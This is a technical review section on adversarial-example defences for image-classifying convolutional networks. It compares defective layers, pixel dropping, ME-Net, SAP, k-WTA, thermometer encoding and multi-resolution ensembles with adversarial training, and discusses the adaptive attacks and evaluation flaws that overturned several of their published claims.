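Luo and colleagues claim that their method involves no gradient masking, and its design supports this claim. The gradient passes unchanged through every working unit, nothing is random after training, and the layer contains no step harder to differentiate than those in an ordinary network.

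Experiments can also reveal gradient masking, because it tends to reverse the usual ranking of attacks by strength. The table shows four common checks on the defective ResNet-18 at $p = 0.3$, based on Luo and colleagues' results.

| Warning sign of gradient masking | Published result |
|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | No: within 4, FGSM leaves 54.51% and PGD 18.93% |
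| Borrowed gradients do more damage than the target's own | No: within 8, the target's own gradients leave 2.86%, and gradients from groups of ordinary networks leave at least 67% |
| A larger limit stops helping the attacker | No: the rate falls from 49.01% to 18.93% and 2.86% as the limit rises from 2 to 4 and 8 |
| A search without gradients finds much closer examples | Unknown: the boundary attack ran only at $p = 0.1$, without a gradient attack for comparison |

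The claim is therefore well supported at $p = 0.3$, although the fourth check is missing and no white-box results exist for the lowest keep probabilities. The absence of gradient masking means that white-box attacks measure robustness fairly, not that the network is robust. At a limit of 8, that measurement is 2.86%.

### An attacker who learns from the target's answers

Between a transfer attacker who knows nothing and a white-box attacker who knows everything, there are attackers who can send pictures to the target and see its answers. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine recent defences against one of them. Their adaptive black-box attack works as follows:

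1. The attacker obtains some or all of the target's training pictures and discards their labels.
2. The attacker sends these pictures, and further synthetic ones, to the target and records its answers as new labels.
3. The attacker trains a source model on the relabelled pictures, so that it imitates the target.
4. The attacker computes perturbations on this source with an ordinary white-box method and sends the results to the target.

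The measure of success is the gain $A = D - V$, where $D$ is the share of adversarial examples that the defended network classifies correctly and $V$ is the share for an undefended network under the same attack. The gain is in percentage points because it is the difference between two percentages, although Mahmood and colleagues describe it as a percentage increase.

Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with all the training pictures. A different set of seven gained less than 25 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Buffer Zones, which combines several networks and rejects a picture when they disagree, gained more than 25 points on both. Its strongest version gained 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points of clean accuracy.

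The nine defences did not include defective networks or Random Mask, so the study gives no direct evidence about them. It is mainly relevant to the role of similarity between the defended network and the attacker's. One defence, the distribution classifier, keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and retrains only a final stage. It gained almost nothing, which Mahmood and colleagues attribute partly to those shared layers. Buffer Zones and Barrage of Random Transforms, two of the defences with large gains, distort the picture so strongly that the whole network needs retraining. These results fit the idea that a defence resists transferred attacks when its features differ from the attacker's, but the two defences also have other strengths. For example, Buffer Zones returns no usable label for a picture it rejects, so the attacker has less to learn from.

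The grey-box figures for defective networks allow a rough comparison on the same scale. When the source network is of the same kind as the target, the defective network at $p = 0.3$ scores 31 points higher than the ordinary one against PGD and 9 points higher against FGSM. It would therefore pass the 25-point mark against PGD but not against FGSM. The studies use different attacks and perturbation limits and differ in which images they count, so these figures can't be used to rank defective networks.

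Relabelling might do less harm to a defective network than the grey-box attack does. A target that fits its training pictures well mostly returns the original labels, which the attacker already had, so the useful information has to come from the synthetic pictures. Mahmood and colleagues found similar trends in the results for their adaptive attacker and for an attacker who used the original labels and made no queries. Putting masks in the source model is probably the more effective adaptation against a defective target, and it needs no queries.

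### Stronger transfer attacks

Attackers can also make perturbations transfer better without learning anything about the target, generally by making them depend less on one source model. They can average the gradient over shifted, resized or otherwise altered copies of the image, disturb the source model's internal features instead of only its final scores, carry momentum from one step to the next, or attack several source models at once.

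Momentum is a small change, but in the study by Mahmood and colleagues, the momentum attack was the most effective of six methods against undefended networks on both datasets.

Luo and colleagues combined four of five ordinary networks into one source, leaving out a different network each time, and ran seven steps of PGD within ℓ∞ = 8. The table compares the average defence rate over these five combined sources with the average over the five single sources, for which the limit was ℓ∞ = 16. All targets have $p = 0.3$.

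| Target | Single sources, limit 16 | Combined sources, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.6% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 57.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| SENet-18 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.2% | 81.4% |

Attacks that combine several source networks do more damage than attacks from a single source, even with half the perturbation limit. The defective DenseNet-121 misclassifies two thirds of the images from an attacker who has never seen a defective network. VGG-19 is barely affected, so the value of the masks depends heavily on the network that uses them.

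Research since 2019 has given attackers other options that neither paper on defective networks tests, including the shifted-copies attack by Dong and colleagues and the adversarially trained sources that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found so effective. A well-matched source may matter more than a sophisticated method, since plain PGD did about as well as a specialised attack among the adversarially trained networks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026).

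In a demanding test of defective networks, the attacker would compute each perturbation on several defective networks with different keep probabilities. These sources would be well matched to the target, and the attacker would not need to know the target's mask or its exact value of $p$.

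## Which other changes to the layers have been tried?

Researchers have altered convolutional networks in many other ways to resist adversarial examples, and some of these designs have since faced attacks built to defeat them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences and found a stronger attack on every one, although nearly all had survived attacks that their own developers had adapted to them. Both studies cover designs that delete part of the signal, as defective layers do, but neither covers defective layers themselves.

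Two techniques for repairing the attacker's gradient recur in these re-tests. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for defences that behave randomly. The attacker averages the gradient over $n$ independent draws $r_i$ of the defence's randomness before taking each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[J_r(x, y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J_{r_i}(x, y).$$

Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when a step in the network has no useful gradient. They keep the real step when computing the network's output, but replace it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step's output is close to its input, the substitute can be the identity function.

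### Dropping pixels

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, apply a random mask to the picture instead of the feature maps. The network classifies $X' = M * X$. As in a defective layer, the mask $M$ keeps each value with probability $p$, but a new mask is drawn for each picture, both in training and in use.

An ordinary ResNet-110 classifies 93.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. At $p = 0.1$, about 307 of a picture's 3,072 values remain. A network trained on such pictures reaches 81.1%, or 83.0% if $p$ varies during training.

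The first-layer filters of the network trained at $p = 0.1$ have nearly all their weight at the centre, so the layer mostly passes on scaled copies of single pixels. This casts some doubt on the claim that gaps disrupt texture but preserve outlines, because detecting an edge also requires comparing neighbouring values, which these filters mostly do not do.

Hosseini and colleagues attacked the network with PGD, using its own gradients averaged over ten masks, and found that accuracy under attack rose as they dropped more pixels. Ten masks may be too few, because at $p = 0.1$ a given value is missing from all ten 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), leaving the attack with no gradient for that value at that step. With 100 masks this would almost never happen.

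*ME-Net* also deletes random pixels, but then fills the gaps. It treats the picture $X$ as a matrix and looks for a simple matrix $\hat{M}$ that agrees with the remaining pixels:

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \lVert \hat{M} \rVert_* \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{M}_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ wherever pixel } (i,j) \text{ remains.}$$

Keeping the nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$, the sum of a matrix's singular values, small favours matrices built from a few repeated row and column patterns. Most CIFAR-10 pictures are close to this form, since fewer than five singular values capture 90% of their energy. The reconstruction is meant to preserve the picture while removing the finer structure of the perturbation.

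The ME-Net paper reports an accuracy of 40.8% against 1,000 steps of BPDA within ℓ∞ = 8. That attack used several restarts but did not average the gradient at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks, which cut the accuracy of a version with a faster reconstruction method from 35% to 15%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of the nuclear-norm version to 13%. Combining ME-Net with adversarial training gave 32%, less than the 40% or more that the same ResNet-18 reaches with adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used during training was too weak.

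When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked only the classifier, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, even though it had never been trained on adversarial examples. Training on incomplete images therefore seems to make a network slightly more robust.

A simpler related defence, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), replaces random pixels with random neighbouring pixels. Tramèr and colleagues list it among the defences that adaptive attacks had already broken.

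### Thinning the activations

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, sets random units to zero in every layer of a network that has already been through ordinary training. It prefers to keep the large ones. In a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, it makes $r$ draws with replacement and picks unit $j$ each time with probability $p_j$. The chance that unit $j$ survives is $q_j$, and survivors grow in proportion:

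$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r, \qquad \hat{h}_j = \begin{cases} h_j / q_j & \text{if drawn at least once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, if five units have values (3.0, 2.9, 0, 0.1, 4.0) and $r = 5$, the three large values survive with probabilities of 83%, 82% and 92%. The value 0.1 survives 5% of the time, and SAP then scales it up to about 2.0. The average output is unchanged, but single passes are noisy, so Dhillon and colleagues average the network's answer over several passes.

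Ordinary dropout was also tested as a control, applied only after training, only during training, or at both stages. None of these made the network more robust to FGSM attacks computed from its own gradients. This partly provides the comparison missing for defective layers, but it does not cover transfer attacks or masks confined to the bottom layers.

Athalye and colleagues reported that their attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0%, but they had tested a faulty version of SAP. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that Carlini, who wrote that version, left out the averaging over passes and doubled the number of draws to make up for the lost accuracy. Against a correct version with 100 passes, the original attack mostly failed. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong class on fewer than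 half of the pictures.

A transfer attack using perturbations computed on the same network without SAP did better, producing the chosen wrong class 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore computed the output with SAP but took the gradient from the plain network, a form of BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, because SAP had hidden the gradient without making the network harder to fool.

Masking the gradient was the stated purpose of *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019). Its k-WTA activation function replaces ReLU and keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer:

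$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, k-WTA turns the five values (3.0, 2.9, 0, 0.1, 4.0) into (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 4.0). If a tiny change to the picture lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the input becomes (2.9, 3.0, 0, 0.1, 4.0) and the output becomes (0, 3.0, 0, 0, 4.0). The first two outputs each change by 3.0, whereas with ReLU they would each change by 0.1. The gradient at the original picture does not reflect this jump, because the second unit's output is zero and stays zero under an infinitesimal change.

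The strongest version of k-WTA keeps 10% of the values, the same share as a defective layer at $p = 0.1$. But the image determines which units k-WTA sets to zero, so an attacker can change the selection by changing the image, which isn't possible with a fixed mask.

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" claimed an accuracy of 13.1% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps that the k-WTA activation function creates in the network's output. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, which took about two million gradient computations per picture. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it, so the activation function had cancelled the benefit of the adversarial training.

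*MeanSparse* (2024) starts from a network that is already adversarially trained and blocks small deviations from a channel's usual value. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, the added step is

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |x - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and it comes before every activation function, with one $\alpha$ for the whole network. If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, everything between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. An attacker who moves a value from 0.15 to 0.28 achieves nothing. Since many activations lie close to the mean, the step removes a lot of room for perturbations while, according to the paper, preserving clean accuracy.

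The step also needs careful testing because its gradient is zero within the blocked range and it amplifies small changes at the edge of that range. For example, moving the input from 0.29 to 0.31 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.31. The repaired attack on SAP suggests checking the defence with gradients taken from the adversarially trained network without the added step.

### Filtering and rescaling the signal

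An ordinary network learns the filters in its first layer. VOneNet replaces that layer with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process what the eyes see. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes its three parts: a bank of Gabor filters, two kinds of non-linear "cell", and random noise that imitates the irregular firing of neurons. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out from the centre. In its simplest form, with $u$ measured across the stripes and $v$ along them, it is

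$$G(u, v) = e^{-(u^2 + v^2)/2s^2} \cos(2\pi f u + \varphi).$$

VOneNet draws the stripes' direction, their frequency $f$ and the filter's size at random from distributions measured in V1 neurons. Half of its 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes at an exact position, and the other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The standard model of a complex cell takes two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart and combines their responses, $a$ and $b$, into $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. If a small shift of the picture changes the responses from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the output stays at 5.

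The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that VOneNet remarkably improves adversarial robustness. It also reports that removing the high-frequency Gabor filters makes the network less robust to white-box attacks but more tolerant of blur. This is evidence against the simplest version of the frequency account, in which a network that can't detect fine detail should be harder to attack. VOneNet's noise makes its robustness harder to assess, because an attack that doesn't average over the noise will make the network look more robust than it is.

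Filtering can also take place deeper in the network, where layers reduce the resolution of their feature maps. Suppose a perturbation adds (+8, −8, +8, −8) to a row of four values. A layer that keeps every second value turns this alternating pattern into (+8, +8), a uniform shift that no later filter can separate from a real change in the signal. This effect is called aliasing. Smoothing the row first would have cancelled the alternating pattern.

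*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) removes the frequencies that cause aliasing before each reduction in resolution. This supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it, and the paper's main claim is about training with a single-step attack such as FGSM. Such training takes little compute but can suddenly fail when the network learns to resist the single step and loses its resistance to attacks with many steps. In the paper's experiments, FrequencyLowCut pooling prevented this failure, while other recent anti-aliasing layers did not.

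Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, studied batch normalisation, which turns each value $x$ in a channel into $(x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. At test time, the layer uses estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training. Adversarial images shift the channel's values, so these estimates no longer fit. When Awais and colleagues computed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the test batch instead, the extra vulnerability of networks with batch normalisation disappeared. They then designed a modified layer, RobustNorm, for use when large batches are not available.

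The result with batch statistics may overstate how well the method works. If every picture in a batch is adversarial, the batch mean includes any shift they share, so subtracting the mean removes that shift. But an attacker who puts one altered picture into a batch of clean ones would barely change the mean, and the correction would not help.

A few designs provably limit how much a perturbation can change the model's output. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), a paper on models that judge image quality, lists orthogonal convolutions among them. An orthogonal layer preserves distances, so $\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert_2 = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$. If every layer is orthogonal and the activation functions do not increase distances, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the gap between two class scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. If the top class leads by more than this, no perturbation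 of that size can change the prediction, whatever attack produced it.

The condition for this guarantee is hard to meet at the usual perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so the correct class's score would need to lead every other by more than 2.46. Few pictures are likely to have such a lead, because the property that stops perturbations from growing also limits how far the network can separate the scores of different pictures.

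### Layers that are random in use

Many defences keep some randomness after training so that the attacker cannot know exactly which network will classify the picture. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes two simple cases: defensive dropout, which leaves dropout switched on, and Gaussian noise added before every convolutional layer.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resizes the picture to a random size and surrounds it with a random border of zeros. Combined with an adversarially trained network, this method came second of 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition, with a score of 0.924. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The competition's attackers could not compute perturbations on the defences themselves. When Athalye and colleagues did so on ImageNet, using EOT, a network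 defended only by random resizing and padding classified 0% of pictures correctly.

Random projection filters, which Dong and Xu introduced in 2023, go further by randomising some of the network's weights. According to *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), the network draws new random filters in some convolutional layers for each training example and for each image it processes after training. Training adjusts only the other weights. The layers with random filters otherwise compute an ordinary convolution.

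A network can work with filters that were not used in training because patches that differ clearly before the layer usually still differ after it. If a layer has $n$ such filters, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance $1/n$, the expected squared length of the $n$ responses equals the squared length of the patch. The same holds for the difference between two patches.

The drawback of random filters is noise. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses them in a network for medical images, but replaces only a fraction of the kernels because replacing too many makes training difficult. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* removes the randomness at inference by fixing the random filters before training. It trains several networks with different draws and takes a majority vote. An attacker doesn't need EOT against this defence, but has to fool most of the networks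 at once. Luo and colleagues tried a similar combination of five defective networks, with random gaps instead of random weights.

### Combining resolutions and depths

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the most ambitious claim for a network without adversarial training. The design turns each CIFAR picture into four versions, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges the smaller ones back to 32. It adds noise and small random changes of position, contrast and colour, and stacks the results into a single 12-channel input. Small linear classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then make separate predictions.

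The reason for using several layers is that an attack on the final answer does not fully fool the earlier ones. When a perturbation makes the network's output "car" for a picture of a dog, the intermediate features still mostly indicate a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate. It has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
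2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or another fixed rank.

Suppose three layers score the classes (dog, car, cat) as (5, 2, 1), (4, 3, 1) and (1, 12, 0), where the attack has pushed the third layer towards "car". The average scores are 3.3, 5.7 and 0.7, so averaging would predict "car". The first step subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −3, −4), (0, −1, −3) and (−11, 0, −12). The second step subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which gives (0, −3, −1), (0, −1, 0) and (−11, 0, −9). The medians are then 0 for dog and −1 for car and cat, so the prediction is "dog".

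Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, limiting perturbations to ℓ∞ = 8. They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%. Perturbations computed on the network also looked like the target class to people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually look meaningful will also be robust.

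Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the networks with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. The 72% came from a larger model that was not public, so their starting point on CIFAR-10 is 61.8%. From the second PGD row to the second-to-last row, each attack adds something to the one in the row above.

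| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

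Removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation causes the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. CrossMax selects one layer's score for each class, and the selection changes as the attack proceeds, so the gradient repeatedly changes abruptly. With plain averaging, every layer contributes smoothly to the gradient, and the resulting examples also fool the original defence with CrossMax in place.

An earlier version of this re-test contained a bug, which Fort (2025) documents in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each stage of the attack measured its limit from the previous stage's output, so perturbations reached up to 20 times the allowed size. Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under the proper limit. The corrected figures of 11% and 14% are compatible with that, since an ordinary network would score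 close to zero, but they are far below the original claims. As with SAP, the corrected attack led to much the same conclusion as the flawed one.

The result also weakens the argument for defective layers based on perturbations that resemble the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues note that both this defence and ME-Net produce such perturbations but have little robustness, so the resemblance is not evidence that a network is hard to fool.

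### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*DeepDefense* (2025) leaves the layers unchanged but adds a training penalty that aligns gradients with features at every layer. A linear score $w \cdot x$ shows why alignment might help. The smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero has length $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient $w$ and the input $x$. This length is greatest when $w$ and $x$ are aligned. The paper claims better results than existing defences, including adversarial training, but the re-tests above repeatedly overturned claims of this kind.

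*NERO-Net* (2026) chooses layers through an evolutionary search for robust convolutional designs. Other recent defences change the output layer by adding dummy classes. Suppose an attack changes a picture's scores to 5.0 for the true class, 5.5 for a dummy class and 1.0 for every other real class. This meets a standard attack's goal, because the true class no longer has the highest score, so the attack need not continue. But the defender treats the dummy class as harmless, so the attack has failed. The attack's gradient is sound, but its objective is wrong for this defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that AutoAttack and similar tools therefore greatly overestimate how robust these defences are.

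### Which designs faced transfer attacks

Hosseini and colleagues tested pixel dropping only with white-box attacks, and the claims for VOneNet and random projection filters also mainly concern white-box attacks. ME-Net has the most informative transfer results. The paper computed perturbations within ℓ∞ = 8 on a separately trained copy of the target and included all CIFAR-10 test images in its results.

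| Target | CW | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 8.9% | 24.8% | 7.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 78.7% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| ME-Net | 93.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% |

In this test ME-Net beats adversarial training by 15 to 28 points. The ranking reverses in the white-box test by Tramèr and colleagues, where ME-Net scores 13% to 15% and adversarial training alone scores more than 40%.

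The k-WTA paper also reports a transfer attack from an independently trained copy, which it describes as the strongest black-box attack. Mahmood and colleagues consider it weak because the attacker made no use of the target's answers. Tramèr and colleagues object that a source with the same design can still have very different internal features. They estimate that even good transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so such attacks cannot refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. This estimate is too low for some undefended targets, such as the ordinary ResNet-18 in the table, which PGD fools on 92% of pictures, but it is a fair warning for defended ones.

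Transferred attacks did the most damage when the source network was nearly identical to the target. For SAP, the source was the plain network underneath, and for the multi-resolution network with CrossMax, it was the same network without CrossMax. An attacker can remove SAP or CrossMax and leave the rest of the network intact. Removing the mask from a defective layer would affect the rest of the network, because the later layers were trained with the gaps and would receive inputs unlike any in their training. The attacker also doesn't need an unmasked copy, since the masked network's own gradient already works.

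## How do these defences compare with adversarial training?

Luo and colleagues claim state-of-the-art resistance to transfer attacks without adversarial training, mostly on the basis of one CIFAR-10 comparison in which a defective network slightly beats adversarially trained ones. That result is weaker than it looks, because the lead comes from clean accuracy and the main baseline comes from another paper's experiments. On handwritten digits, adversarial training is far ahead in the published figures.

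### The published results

This comparison uses the same defective network and attacks as the comparison with SpatialDropout and DropBlock. The network's masks use $p = 0.07$, and the attacks are generated on an ordinary wide residual network with perturbations of up to 8.

Luo and colleagues also compare this network with two other defences. One is standard adversarial training, introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The other is thermometer encoding (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018, *Thermometer Encoding*), which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros and adds adversarial training. The number in brackets is the length of the row. The last two columns divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

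| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Share kept, FGSM | Share kept, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.39% | 52.88% | 15.98% | 55.4% | 16.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 85.60% | 86.00% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Thermometer encoding (16) | 89.88% | – | 88.25% | – | 98.2% |
| Thermometer encoding (32) | 90.30% | – | 86.60% | – | 95.9% |
| Defective, $p = 0.07$ | 91.12% | 86.24% | 88.43% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

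The defective network leads adversarial training by 2.4 points against PGD and 0.6 points against FGSM. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error for such a gap is about half a point, so the FGSM result is close to a tie, as is the network's 0.18-point lead over thermometer encoding with 16 levels.

The defective network's lead over adversarial training comes entirely from its clean accuracy, which is 3.8 points higher. PGD lowers its accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 1.3 for the adversarially trained network, and FGSM lowers it by 4.9 points, compared with 1.7. The adversarially trained network therefore resists the perturbations better, but the defective network still has higher total accuracy in this test.

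### Where the baseline figures come from

The three figures for adversarial training exactly match the ones Madry and colleagues published in 2017, so Luo and colleagues almost certainly copied them. They may also have copied the thermometer figures, which have no entries in the FGSM column. The defences in the table were therefore not all tested against the same perturbations.

The copied figures come from a similar test. Madry and colleagues computed the perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy of their own network, with the same limit and PGD settings as the newer test. But their network is ten times as wide as a basic residual network, and the one in the newer test is four times as wide. It is impossible to tell whether the two attacks were equally strong without testing both targets on the same set of perturbations.

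The choice of source matters far more than the margins in the table. Madry and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained network against three sources:

| Source of the perturbations | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained copy | 85.6% | 86.0% | – |
| Adversarially trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| The network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |

Like defective networks, adversarially trained networks are easier to fool with examples made on a network of their own kind. Against PGD, an adversarially trained target scores 22 points lower when the source is also adversarially trained than when it is an ordinary network. This drop is about nine times as large as the target's shortfall against the defective network. No published test measures this effect for defective networks at a perturbation limit of 8 or for $p = 0.07$.

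The choice of row greatly affects ME-Net's lead over adversarial training in the ME-Net paper's transfer test. The paper's figures for adversarial training (78.7%, 67.0% and 64.2%) are identical to the middle row of this table. ME-Net leads that row by 25 to 28 points for FGSM and PGD, but would lead the top row by only about 6. The fair baseline depends on whether the source model used against ME-Net also had ME-Net's defence.

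### An earlier version with filtered pictures

The Random Mask paper contains an earlier version of the comparison, with a ResNet-18 masked at $p = 0.15$ and the same three figures for adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 95.33% | 26.99% | 7.56% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 85.60% | 86.00% |
| Random Mask, $p = 0.15$ | 90.08% | 86.31% | 90.30% |

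The masked network appears to be more accurate under PGD than on clean pictures. If both figures covered the same pictures, the attack would have corrected more mistakes than it caused, which is very unlikely. The attack figures probably leave out pictures that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

An appendix to the paper supports this. It includes the same FGSM figure of 86.31% among results for 5,000 pictures that the source model classifies correctly. The rates for the most heavily masked networks are again higher than their clean accuracy would allow, so these results must also exclude pictures that the target misclassifies even without an attack.

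If the PGD figure also excludes them, the masked network's accuracy over all pictures is about 0.903 × 90.08%, or 81%. That is nearly five points below adversarial training, whereas the table shows the masked network four points above it. The baseline counts every test picture, so the two rows measure accuracy on different sets of pictures.

The later comparison seems to avoid this mistake. Luo and colleagues say it covers the entire validation set, and the figures are consistent with that, because the defective network's accuracy under both attacks is below its clean accuracy.

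### Handwritten digits

Both groups also ran transfer attacks on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used the same PGD settings, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues attacked five designs with perturbations from five ordinary networks, but did not compare the results with adversarial training.

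| Target | Average without masks | Average at $p = 0.3$ | Range at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 48.1% | 25.9–75.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.1% | 23.5% | 10.9–39.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.4% | 22.7% | 3.4–58.9% |
| SENet-18 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 12.0–51.6% |
| VGG-19 | 14.4% | 44.2% | 29.1–70.6% |

The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues is 96.4% accurate on PGD examples generated with a different architecture and 96.0% accurate on those generated with an adversarially trained copy. Under a white-box PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, its accuracy is 89.3%. Every defective network, though much larger, is far less accurate against transferred perturbations than this network is under the white-box attack.

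The two papers use different source networks, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 90 points. The choice of images hardly matters, because every network has a clean accuracy of around 99%. The keep probability matters more. Luo and colleagues report no MNIST results below $p = 0.3$, and on CIFAR-10 lower values gave much stronger resistance.

The texture argument cannot explain most of the masks' benefit, at least on this dataset. Pen strokes on a plain background have almost no texture, so there is little reliance on texture for the masks to reduce. Yet the masks raise ResNet-18's average defence rate from 7% to 48%.

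### What became of thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding compares each pixel value with a series of evenly spaced thresholds. With $l$ levels and pixel values from 0 to 1, the digit at position $k$ is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A perturbation of 8/255, about 0.03, raises it to 0.69 and leaves the code unchanged. The same perturbation raises 0.69 to 0.72, which crosses the 0.7 threshold and changes one digit. The encoding is meant to break the near-linear behaviour that lets many tiny changes add up to a large one.

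The code is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so it has no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed their own attack on the encoded values and used it for adversarial training. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA. They used the ramp $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$, which rises steadily above the threshold, as the smooth substitute for each digit. They limited the perturbation to 0.031, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

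| Network | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47% |

Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used during training, which did not expose the network to the stronger perturbations that BPDA finds.

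The original results already showed a warning sign of gradient masking. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack.

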